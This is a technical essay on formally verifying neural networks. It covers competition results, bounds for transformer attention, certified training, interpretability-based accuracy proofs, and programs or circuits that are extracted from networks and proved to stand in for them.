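In the 2026 competition, thirteen tools ran on rented computers of equal cost. The main track had 24 sets of queries. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 sets and eight teams for the year before. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in 2026, or 94 percent, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. A deliberately simple entry, which looks for a counterexample and then computes bounds without splitting, solved 46 percent. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the sets, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

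| Network | Property | Parameters | Proofs | Counter-examples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | suitable advice over a range of flight conditions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | same class for similar sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | same label after small pixel changes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | same label after small pixel changes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
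| VGG16 image classifier | same label after small pixel changes | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | same label after small pixel changes | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | same label after small pixel changes | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, but left more than a third of the queries unresolved on transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The number of inputs that can vary also matters. Some of the VGG16 queries let only a single pixel change, so most neurons probably stay either on or off across all the allowed inputs. In another set of queries, the networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the best tools solved 20 of the 21 queries.

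The 94 percent is not a success rate for neural networks in general, because the participants vote on which sets count in the main track, and people who propose a set often simplify the networks first. For example, the competition's object detector has a much smaller core than the original, and its vision transformers have only two or three layers. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, complain that verified models are not real models. They put the competition's networks at a few hundred to a few million parameters. That range leaves out the larger VGG16, but language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters.

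Verifiers also have bugs. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers, while α,β-CROWN gave one. A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample, because it comes to light only if someone finds a real counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 queries, compared with α,β-CROWN's 123. The people who built that set had already removed most queries with counterexamples, so we can't tell from it whether ACT's extra proofs are right. ACT's ten errors on other sets are a reason to doubt those proofs.

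Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but a computer rounds after each operation, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. The overflow in binary search comes from the same kind of gap between mathematical and computer arithmetic. The organisers therefore run each claimed counterexample on one fixed software version. This makes the scoring reproducible, but it can't settle every case very close to the boundary.

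One remedy is for the verifier to write out a proof that a small, independent program can check, as Isabelle does for seL4. The organisers hope to eventually require such proofs. Elboher and colleagues point out that the proofs can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because they must record every split. They propose proving the property on a smaller network, then proving that the smaller network's possible outputs include all those of the original. To do this, a tool merges neurons with similar limits, whether or not they stand for related things, and widens the next layer's limits to cover the error. Elboher and colleagues had not yet implemented the proposal when they published it.

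### Transformers

Attention makes transformers harder to bound than other networks of the same size. In an ordinary layer, a neuron multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights, so linear bounds on those values carry through easily. In attention, the score that sets how much one token draws on another is a product of two values that both depend on the input.

Suppose two such values, q and k, each lie between −1 and 1. The standard upper limit on their product is qk ≤ q − k + 1. If q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, but this limit is 3. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) adds a second limit, qk ≤ k − q + 1, which is exactly −1 at that point but 3 at the opposite corner, where q = −1 and k = 1. The smaller of the two limits is always at least as tight as either one, but it is no longer a straight-line limit. Liu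 and colleagues express it with a ReLU so they can use the existing techniques for ReLU neurons. They ran 1,400 queries on ten small models that classify the sentiment of a text, and for most of them the new method was more precise than the earlier one, though slower. They say transformer verification is still "at a very early stage".

Attention then turns the scores s₁, …, s_K into weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

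weight of token j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

Every weight depends on every score. The verifier typically has an interval for each score and must find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) prove that there is always a worst case with every score at one end of its interval. With 49 tokens there are 2⁴⁹ such combinations, but they show that checking 50 is enough. The verifier sorts the tokens by their coefficients in the sum and tries every possible cutoff, giving the tokens below it their highest scores and the rest their lowest.

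On tiny attention models that tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, the method raised the share of correctly classified pictures with a proof from 20 to 78 percent when each pixel could change by up to 0.03. On other small models, it took less than a tenth of a second per query, compared with several minutes for branch and bound. But the share fell to 26 percent when pixels could change by 0.05, and to 13 percent for a model that classifies all ten digits, with changes of only 0.02. Part of the remaining error arises because the method, as in the two-neuron network, treats the scores as independent, although they all depend on the same picture.

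The competition's language queries leave out the transformer. In the safeNLP set, a language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the vector. One of these networks detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. To build the set, each sentence was reworded in many ways, and the smallest box was drawn around the resulting vectors. A proof shows that the small network gives the right class everywhere in the box. It doesn't cover the language model that produces the vectors, so the vector for a new rewording could fall outside the box, where there is no guarantee.

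*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers a complete language model, but its result is weaker than a proof. It checks whether the next token predicted by GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, stays the same when the vectors for the input tokens move within a small radius. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor, and a sound verifier would need a proof that this factor is always large enough. With a factor of 2, random sampling and targeted attacks found no wrong certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 reduced the share of certified cases at one radius from 54 to 40 percent. Ladner and Althoff apply verifiers to single layers of GPT-2 and to networks that imitate those layers, and they write that the verifiers don't yet scale to the full model.

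### Training a network to be verifiable

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. A tool called ReluSplitter can make a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that more of its neurons are undecided, without changing any output. The difficulty therefore depends partly on how the weights express the function, which training can influence.

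Certified training does this by computing, for each training picture, limits on the network's scores over all slightly altered versions of the picture. It then penalises the worst result that those limits allow, as well as ordinary mistakes. This favours weights that give correct answers and tight limits. Similarly, programmers write code in a form that a type checker can handle.

The loss in accuracy is large. The competition includes networks trained with one of the best current methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The first number below is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly. The second is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proved that no allowed change alters the label.

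| Largest change to each colour value | Network | Correct | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% |

Good networks with ordinary training label more than 95 percent of these pictures correctly. Networks with certified training therefore make at least three times as many errors even at the smaller change, and they mislabel more than two in five pictures at the larger one. Dolcetti and colleagues mention this loss of accuracy as a reason few people use such training in practice. The seL4 team also designed their system to be easy to verify, but lost much less performance by doing so.

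Some of the gap between the two columns may come from the verifier. At a change of 2/255, α,β-CROWN reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per picture on 14.3 percent of the pictures for the wide network and 6.6 percent for the standard one. If all of those pictures were safe, the wide network would score 74.6 percent and the standard one 72.6 percent, which would put the wide network ahead. So a network can look less robust than another just because it is harder to verify.

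### Is understanding necessary?

For modest networks, it is possible to prove properties that people care about without understanding how the networks work. Verifiers proved 139 such properties of the ACAS Xu networks, and nobody had to work out how those networks choose an instruction. The verifiers produced bounds and long lists of cases, from which a reader learns almost nothing about the networks' workings.

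The necessity claim is about large networks, and the closest thing to a counterexample among them is VGG16, which has 138 million parameters. Each of those 18 proofs covers only pictures almost identical to one picture, and a guarantee for another picture requires a new proof. Proofs that cover every input of interest exist only for much smaller networks. One set of queries in the competition tests whether a safety condition holds throughout the range of states that a controlled machine can be in. The best tools solved all 12 queries, but the networks have at most 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

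Methods that ignore the meaning of a network's internals have so far proved properties of large networks only on small regions of input, and of small networks on large regions. They have proved very little about language models, and faster verifiers wouldn't remove the difficulty of writing a specification. This is some support for the necessity claim, but I wouldn't put much weight on it, because the limits may be temporary. In 2017, verifying a network with 300 neurons could take days, but within a few years verifiers could handle larger networks. Better evidence for the claim would be a property that covers a wide range of inputs to a large network and that people could prove only after understanding the network. No such proof exists yet.

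## Does understanding a network make the proof shorter?

For very small networks, people have written proofs that start from an explanation of how the network works. The main example is Gross and colleagues' work on the transformers that pick out the largest of four numbers. Running these networks on every possible list already establishes their accuracy, so Gross and colleagues wanted to find out whether an explanation allows a proof that takes much less computation, and how much of a network's actual accuracy such a proof can still guarantee.

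### How the transformers find the largest number

Each transformer has 8,320 weights, and training one took less than an hour on an ordinary processor. The training data were 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5 percent of all possible lists.

The network represents each of the four numbers in the list as a vector of 32 values and adds another vector for the number's position. It then computes an attention score for each number, which depends on that number and the last one. The network applies softmax to these scores, averages the four vectors using the resulting weights, and converts the average into a score for each of the 64 possible answers. A separate connection skips the attention step and adds a contribution from the last number alone.

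Because these networks have no MLP, people can multiply their weight matrices together in advance. This produces three tables, each with 64 rows and 64 columns:

- The attention table contains the attention score of every number for every possible last number.
- The copying table contains the amount that attention on a number adds to each answer's score.
- The direct table contains the amount that the last number adds to each answer's score through the separate connection.

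Two smaller tables contain the effects of position.

Gross and colleagues read their explanation off these tables. The rows of the attention table are almost identical, so the last number hardly affects the scores, and the score rises by about 1.24 from each number to the next. After softmax, 41, for example, gets about 3.4 times as much weight as 40. In nearly every row of the copying table, the largest entry is the one for the number itself, which is about 22 points above the others on average. The exceptions, the numbers from 0 to about 6, matter only in lists with nothing larger, which is about one list in 7,000. Entries in the direct table are typically around 2.5, and the effects of position are smaller still. Removing the effect of position on attention changed average accuracy only from 99.92 to 99.93 percent.

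In the list (12, 30, 41, 7), 41 gets almost all the weight, and the network answers 41. The list (40, 40, 40, 41) is harder because 41 gets only about 53 percent of the weight and the three 40s share the rest. With average values in the copying table, 41 would score only about 1.5 points above 40, and the direct table could reverse that order. Lists with a close runner-up are also difficult for the proofs.

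### Length and tightness

Each proof consists of a checking program and a theorem about it. The program takes the network's weights and returns a number, and the theorem is that this number is never higher than the network's accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a network therefore proves a lower bound on its accuracy. The theorem is short compared with the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. They measure its tightness by dividing the proved bound by the real accuracy.

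The explanation only influences the design of the program. For example, a program might rely on the rows of the attention table being almost identical, but it also has to measure how much they differ and allow for the difference. If the explanation doesn't fit some network, the program still returns a valid bound, but a low one. It can therefore run on any network with the same architecture, and Gross and colleagues ran 102 programs on all 151 networks. They proved their theorems for exact real numbers and left the effects of rounding to later work.

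The baseline is brute force, which runs the network on all 16.8 million lists to get its exact accuracy. This takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations and uses no explanation of how the network works.

### Replacing lists with tables

The next program is called cubic because its cost grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It relies on a fact about averages, which is easiest to see if we ignore position. Take the list (12, 30, 41, 7) and a wrong answer, say 35. For each number t in the list, let w_t be e to the power of its attention score, and let v_t be the amount by which attention on t favours 35 over 41. The attention step then favours 35 by

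(v₁₂w₁₂ + v₃₀w₃₀ + v₄₁w₄₁ + v₇w₇) / (w₁₂ + w₃₀ + w₄₁ + w₇)

which should be well below zero. Now write the same fraction for the lists (12, 12, 41, 7) and (30, 30, 41, 7). Their numerators add up to exactly twice the numerator above, and their denominators to twice the denominator. A fraction formed in this way always lies between the two it came from. The original list therefore can't be worse than the worse of the two simpler lists. The direct connection makes no difference to this, since all three lists end in 7.

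Gross and colleagues prove a version of this that allows for position. The program then only has to consider lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 such combinations. For each one, the program tries every possible number of copies of the third number and assumes the most harmful order. This takes about 34 million (2²⁵) operations, four million times fewer than brute force. The average guarantee is 95.31 percent.

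Most of this argument would work for any network of the same design, whatever it had learned. The main property of the trained weights that the program relies on is that position has little effect. If position had a large effect, assuming the worst order would make the bound useless.

The remaining 100 programs are sub-cubic, and they rely on more of the explanation. Checking every combination of three numbers would take at least cubic time, so they treat parts of the network separately. Since attention rises with the size of a number and hardly depends on the last number, a program can put all the numbers well below the largest into one group. It counts a list as correct only if the network would still be right with the most harmful members of that group in the list. If the second-largest number is too close to the largest, it counts the list as wrong. It also assumes that the direct table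 does the most harm it could for any last number.

Treating parts separately can make the guarantee much weaker. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, f and g, which both depend on the largest number. If the largest number is 20, both are 0. If it is 50, f is 10 and g is −10. The sum is always 0, but a program that finds the lowest value of each part separately would add f = 0 to g = −10 and get a lower bound of −10. Bound propagation gave too loose a bound for the two-neuron network for the same reason. Gross and colleagues reduce the problem by moving the average value of g for each largest number into f, so that the program uses the worst case only for what is left of g. This raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with about the same number of operations.

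Some programs also simplify the tables. The attention table consists of a main pattern, which a single repeated row can describe, plus a small remainder. The main pattern has a singular value (a standard measure of size) of about 7,800, while the next largest is 13. A program can calculate with the main pattern and set a limit on how much the remainder could change the result.

| Program | What it relies on | Operations | Proved accuracy |
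|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | separate tables, little effect of position | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | also, little attention on numbers far below the largest | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Simplified attention | also, one main pattern in the attention table | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Simplified attention and direct tables | also, one main pattern in the direct table | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
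| As above, with a cheaper check of attention | the same | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The guarantee depends heavily on the method of limiting the remainder. When Gross and colleagues used a standard limit based only on singular values for the direct table, the guarantee fell to about 57 of the 16.8 million lists. Their better method uses the fact that adding the same amount to all 64 scores doesn't change which answer wins, so only differences between scores can cause a wrong answer. With the direct table simplified and the attention table unchanged, that method guaranteed 63.3 percent of the lists.

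The advantage over brute force is clearer for longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, some of them on lists of twenty numbers. For those lists, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training OpenAI's GPT-3. The cubic program took less than two minutes and proved an average accuracy of at least 88.4 percent, compared with about 99.5 percent estimated by sampling. Gross and colleagues did not compare the program with a verifier such as α,β-CROWN, so we can't tell from this result whether a method that ignores the explanation could have done as well.

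### Two findings about understanding

Gross and colleagues report that shorter proofs use more understanding. They measure understanding by counting the numbers a program still has to look up after taking the explanation into account. Brute force needs 64 scores for each of 16.8 million lists, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic program needs the five tables, which contain 12,800 numbers. The sub-cubic programs need about 4,000 to 8,000.

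Part of this relation follows from the paper's measure of understanding, because a program with fewer numbers to look up will usually do fewer operations. The sub-cubic programs also differ little in actual length. For some, the number of operations grows more slowly as networks get larger, but at this size they all take between 2²¹ and 2²² operations.

The copying table is better evidence. Gross and colleagues could describe what it does, but not how the network copies 64 different numbers through vectors of only 32 values. They also found no fast way to check that part, so every program had to multiply out the matrices. Working on the proofs also improved their understanding of the network. When they replaced every row of the direct table with the average row, the bound barely changed, and they learned from this that the direct contribution hardly depends on the last number.

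More faithful explanations also give tighter bounds. The 151 networks learned the same method, but the attention table is closer to a single pattern in some than in others. On average, the main pattern is about 620 times the size of the next one. Networks with a higher ratio tended to get better bounds from programs that simplify the attention table. For the type of program with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41 percent of the variation between networks. With longer lists or more possible numbers, it accounted for 22 to 42 percent.

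On a single graph of all the programs, the relation reverses, and programs that use more of the explanation prove less. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data. Gross and colleagues compare an explanation to compression. A short description of a network usually leaves something out, and the more a proof relies on the description, the more of those omissions it has to allow for.

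### Structureless noise

Gross and colleagues use "structureless noise" to mean the part of a network that an explanation leaves out and in which they can find no pattern. The attention table shows why this noise has little effect on the list transformers' answers but greatly weakens the proofs' guarantees.

The table is the product of four matrices. Suppose we replace each matrix with its main pattern, leaving out a small remainder with no entry larger than ε. One part of the resulting error in the product comes from multiplying the four remainders together. Each of the three matrix multiplications adds up 32 products per entry, so every entry in this part of the error is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms, each no larger than ε⁴.

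If the signs of the terms are random, most of the terms cancel, and the sum is typically no more than about 181ε⁴, since 181 is the square root of 32,768. But unless there is a known reason for the cancellation, a proof has to cover the case where all the terms have the same sign, and the sum could then be as large as 32,768ε⁴. The other parts of the error, which mix remainders with main patterns, grow in the same way, though less. When Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices separately like this, their limit on the error in the attention table was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy they could prove was trivial.

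Multiplying the four matrices together avoids the problem in these networks, because the product's remainder is small and a program can measure it directly. This works only because the matrices follow each other with nothing in between. In a deeper network, each layer applies a nonlinear function before the next one, so multiplying matrices can't turn the whole network into a table.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how the limits grow from layer to layer. Let e be the largest possible error after one layer, and let L be the largest factor by which the next layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. The limit after the next layer is then

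L × e + the new error from that layer

If each layer can up to triple an existing error (L = 3) and adds a new error of 0.01, the upper bound on the total error after twelve layers is about 2,657. The real error might still be close to 0.01, because a layer may shrink most differences even if it can triple some. Getting a tighter bound would require proving that the layers don't stretch the errors that actually occur.

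Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases nobody can give a brief, understandable reason why errors don't build up across layers, so there may be no short proof that they don't. The errors may stay small only because they are unrelated to each other. A proof would then need a reason that nobody has found, as with the Collatz loop. This could happen even if people had correctly explained every part of the network that matters for its behaviour.

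### Two tasks from mathematics

Two follow-up papers applied the method to networks that already had published explanations. Jason Gross is an author of both, so this is not yet independent confirmation.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging things. Five objects have 120 permutations. Each network receives two of these and has to name the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are only 14,400 possible pairs, and the networks have one hidden layer of neurons.

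Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that such a network represents permutations as matrices and multiplies them. Stander and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each neuron responds to whole families of related permutations, called cosets. Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both groups' observations. The network learns a set of points that the permutations rearrange, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space, and has at least one neuron for each pair.

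They turned their explanation into a checking program with three steps:

1. It builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly, and finds how far the right answer's score is above the next highest. Because of the symmetry, this margin is the same for every pair of permutations, so running the ideal network once is enough.
2. For each pair, it computes a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones.
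3. It counts the pair as correct if the margin is larger than the limit.

The symmetry lets one check cover every case, as the arbitrary pass does in the proof of the written loop. For the real network, though, the program still has to account for every way the weights differ from the ideal.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Their program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. For 45 of the networks, it proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent. The bounds were near 100 percent for about half the networks and 0 for the rest. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks in the second group did not fit their explanation. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. The average bound was 91.7 percent for the 55 networks that did fit, and 50.4 percent for all 100.

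A program based on the coset explanation proved nothing about any of the networks, even though the explanation had passed the usual experiments, in which researchers alter parts of the network. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network for which the coset explanation couldn't be right, and the results still supported it. Attempting a proof revealed gaps in the explanation that the experiments had missed.

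*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents proofs of this kind as a general way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose bound is weaker evidence against it, because the checking program could be badly written. Wu and colleagues concede that they may have written their program for the coset explanation to allow for worse cases than necessary.

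Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a network that adds numbers on a 59-hour clock, where 40 + 30 is 11. It is a transformer with fixed attention and an MLP of 512 neurons, and it gives the right answer for every pair of numbers. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but had checked this only by running the MLP on every input.

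Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates the area under a curve. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the exact area is

∫ ReLU[cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(a + b − c))

where φ runs over a full circle from −π to π. The network uses several values of ω, and each completes a whole number of turns in 59 hours. The right-hand side is highest when c is the correct sum, so adding up these scores points to the right answer. An MLP can't compute an integral exactly, but each neuron acts as one thin rectangle under the curve, with its own value of φ. Adding up the neurons gives roughly the area.

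This explanation also gives a limit on the error. Once a simpler linear part is separated out, the slope of the curve is never more than 2, so a rectangle's height can be wrong by at most twice the distance from the point where the neuron samples the curve. A program can add up these maximum errors with work proportional to the number of neurons, without running the network on any inputs. The resulting limits were 48 to 70 percent of the average size of the correct value, depending on ω, while the real errors were between 3 and 5 percent.

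The gap has the same cause as in the list transformers. Some rectangles are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues didn't know how to account for this without losing the saving in computation. Their limits apply to the output of the MLP and don't prove that the network adds correctly. The limits are still evidence for the explanation, because a limit of 100 percent or more wouldn't have ruled anything out. Yip and colleagues also trained another 150 networks and found the same pattern in most of them.

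### Towards language models

In all these cases, someone had to study the network and write a checking program by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes a way to automate this for language models using a crosscoder, a type of replacement network that represents the activations of many layers with a single set of features. A program could compare what each layer does to these features with what the crosscoder predicts for the next layer, and combine the errors using the formula for L and e above.

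The program treats the features separately to limit the amount of computation, but neurons combine them. Suppose one feature adds 3 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 2. The neuron's output is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, but treating the features separately gives ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3, and a proof must account for every such difference.

The experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple English stories, and models from the Pythia family. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature at a neuron accounts for about 30 percent of the total on average. Penalising the other features during training raised this to 80 percent but made the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations about 20 percent worse. In a test that kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer, crosscoders trained with a milder penalty retained 63 percent of the performance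 that the full crosscoder recovers, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary crosscoder.

These changes make the errors smaller, but the limits for a whole language model still don't rule anything out. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports useful limits only for single MLP layers. These limits, like the ones Ladner and Althoff computed for GPT-2, cover one layer at a time. That keeps the errors from compounding, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the model's final output.

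### Is understanding sufficient?

The proof for the written program takes three short checks and shows that every answer is right for lists of any length. For the transformers that handle four numbers, the best bound that doesn't rely on brute force takes 34 million operations to compute. It allows for about 787,000 wrong answers, while the average network gives about 13,000. Lists of another length require a new network and another run of the checking program, although the theorem behind that program stays the same.

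The explanation of the transformer, "give more weight to larger numbers and copy them", is almost as short as the invariant for the loop. But the invariant is exactly true of the program, while the explanation is only approximately true of the transformer, and most of the difficulty of the proof comes from the approximation.

The evidence so far gives limited support to the sufficiency claim, that full understanding is enough for a proof. The cubic bound is close to the real accuracy, but the program that computes it relies mostly on the network's design and very little on what the network learned. The programs in the table that rely more on the explanation can guarantee an accuracy of between 28 and 70 percent, even though the explanation does well in the usual experiments. Understanding in the ordinary sense is therefore not enough to prove most of what these networks can do.

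A defender of the claim can reply that nobody fully understood the networks. The permutation networks best support this reply, because a better explanation raised the bound from 0 to nearly 100 percent for almost half of them. Explaining how the copying table works might similarly improve the bounds for the list transformers. But full understanding would then have to include the reason the leftover errors cancel, and if there is no such reason, a better explanation can't supply it. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could assume typical errors instead of the worst ones, which would mean giving up strict proof.

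## Can an extracted program or circuit stand in for the network?

Gross and colleagues' proofs work on the network's own weights, and the parts that nobody can explain weaken the guarantees. Another approach keeps those parts out of the main proof. Researchers look for a readable object g, such as a program or a circuit, that behaves like the network f. They prove the property for g, where every step has a known reason, and then carry the result over to f.

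### Carrying a proof over

Suppose f and g each give a score to every possible answer and choose the answer with the highest score. Someone proves that, on every input in some region, g scores the safe answer at least 2 points above any other. Someone also proves that, on the same inputs, no score from f differs from g's by more than 0.5. In the worst case, f scores the safe answer 0.5 lower than g does and the runner-up 0.5 higher. The safe answer still leads by 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so f chooses it too. In general, if g's lead is at least m and the scores never differ by more than δ, then f's lead is at least

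m − 2δ

and the proof carries over whenever δ is less than half of m.

The inference is sound, but the limit on the difference between f and g is itself a claim about the network. It covers every input in the region, including inputs nobody has tried, so testing can't establish it. Even if g is easy to read, a proof that f stays close to it has to account for f's actual weights.

In the list task, the written loop could serve as g. It can match the transformers only partially, because they get some lists wrong. Gross and colleagues' checking programs compute a lower bound on the share of lists where the loop and a transformer agree. The cubic program takes 34 million operations to do this, so most of the effort goes into proving the match.

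Filan, as well as Tegmark and Omohundro, suggested running g and discarding f, which removes the need to show that the two match. The proof about g then covers the system in use, and any difference from f only affects how well the system performs. But g has to do everything people wanted the network to do.

### Programs extracted from networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that turns small trained networks into Python programs automatically. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time. After each item, the network updates a vector called its hidden state and computes an output from it, using the same weights every time. MIPS has four steps:

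1. It searches for the smallest network that gets every answer right in a test on 65,536 examples.
2. It simplifies the weights. Many sets of weights compute the same function, so MIPS picks a simple one and rounds any weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It looks for a pattern in the hidden states. If they form separate clusters or lie on a regular grid, MIPS labels them with bits or whole numbers, which turns the network into a table of states and updates.
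4. It searches for short formulas that reproduce the table.

An extracted program may be unreadable without the simplification step. For example, one network adds up the last five numbers it has read. Without simplification, MIPS turned it into a program whose variables start at values such as 198, −11 and 483, and whose output is 483 minus one of the variables. With simplification, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them up.

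Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 tasks that recurrent networks had learned perfectly, as far as tests could show. It produced a correct program for 32 of them. They also asked GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best language models, to write programs from examples of inputs and outputs. It solved 30 tasks, but failed 13 that MIPS solved. Current language models would probably solve many more. A language model's program isn't derived from the trained network, but that doesn't affect a proof about the program if people are going to run it instead of the network.

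The task closest to the list task is to output the largest number so far after each item, and MIPS failed on it. Michaud and colleagues had included such tasks because they expected ReLU networks to learn them easily. The networks did learn them, so an algorithm that is easy to learn isn't necessarily easy to extract. Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure across the 62 tasks. Sometimes the hidden states are so noisy that a few entries in the table are wrong, and no simple formula fits. In other cases, the network stores information in continuous quantities, which MIPS can't represent.

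The clearest success is a program that adds binary numbers. When Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 hidden states of the network, they found four tight clusters. These correspond to two bits, the latest digit of the answer and the carry. With clearer names for the variables, the program is:

```
carry := 0
for each pair of digits c, d, starting from the right:
    output 1 if carry + c + d is odd, otherwise 0
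    carry := 1 if carry + c + d > 1, otherwise 0
```

This is the method children learn at school, in binary. A proof needs one invariant: after i digits, the output so far plus 2ⁱ times the carry equals the sum of the parts of the two numbers already read. Each pass preserves it because carry + c + d always equals the new digit plus twice the new carry. Michaud and colleagues wrote a proof by hand in Dafny. Max Tegmark, one of MIPS's creators, presented the example in a talk called *Provably Safe AI* and emphasised that the proof covers "any numbers whatsoever", not just those in the training data.

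The proof covers the program but not the network, because Dafny never receives the weights. MIPS gets from the weights to the program by rounding and labelling clusters, and Michaud and colleagues check the result by testing it. The program in the paper adds ten-digit binary numbers, so someone could run the network on all of the roughly one million pairs. With longer numbers, there are soon too many pairs to test. The network's hidden state might also drift a little with each digit until it leaves its cluster, while the program's carry is always exactly 0 or 1.

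For a network this small, proving that it matches the program looks feasible. One could draw a small ball around the centre of each cluster and first check that the starting state lies in the right ball. The second check is that, for each of the four balls and each of the four pairs of digits, the network sends every point in the ball into the correct next ball. The third is that the output from every point in a ball rounds to the correct digit. Together these would prove that the network agrees with the program on numbers of any length, apart from rounding errors. "The hidden state is in the right ball" would be an invariant of the network, and the checks are ordinary queries for a verifier. This method works only because the hidden states form clusters, which doesn't happen in every network.

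*Provably safe systems* instead proposes replacing the network. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that verified programs in use will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Networks would still help discover algorithms, write code and find proofs, but people would keep control of the specification. In his talk, Tegmark also predicted that most of a large language model's parameters will turn out to store facts, not algorithms. People could then move the facts into a database and prove things about the small part that remains.

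If he is right, the part we need to verify might be much smaller than the whole model. But the evidence so far comes from programs of a few lines. MIPS searched networks with at most 128 numbers in the hidden state, and the lists had 10 or 20 items. Addition also has an exact specification, unlike most tasks people give to language models.

### Circuits that provably match

A circuit is a less ambitious choice for g, because it consists of parts of the network itself. Researchers usually test a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero or to an average value, then comparing its outputs with the full network's on sample inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the samples with a proof. It joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, in which both receive the same input. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that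 their outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance for every input in a region.

To find a circuit, the method starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time. If what remains still matches the whole network, the component stays out. The paper compares a version that checks the match on samples with one that runs the verifier at each step. The components are neurons in the digit network and filters in the others. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole picture.

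| Task | Components in network | In circuit from samples | Sampled circuits that match in whole region | In circuit with proof | Time to find with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Runway pictures | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

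Finding a circuit from samples took less than a second, but most of these circuits did not match the network on some inputs close to the samples. The circuits with proofs match the network everywhere in the region the proofs cover, and are only slightly larger. A circuit can therefore pass the usual tests and still fail on a picture that is almost the same.

However, each circuit's guarantee is narrow, covering only small changes to a group of three pictures. The digit network has 10,479 parameters and is 95 percent accurate, which is poor for this task. For the three networks that classify pictures, the experiments also don't support the inference from g to f, because Hadad and colleagues bound the difference only for the score of the correct answer. Carrying over a claim about which answer scores highest also requires bounding the differences for the other scores. Their method allows this,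 but the verifier would have more to prove.

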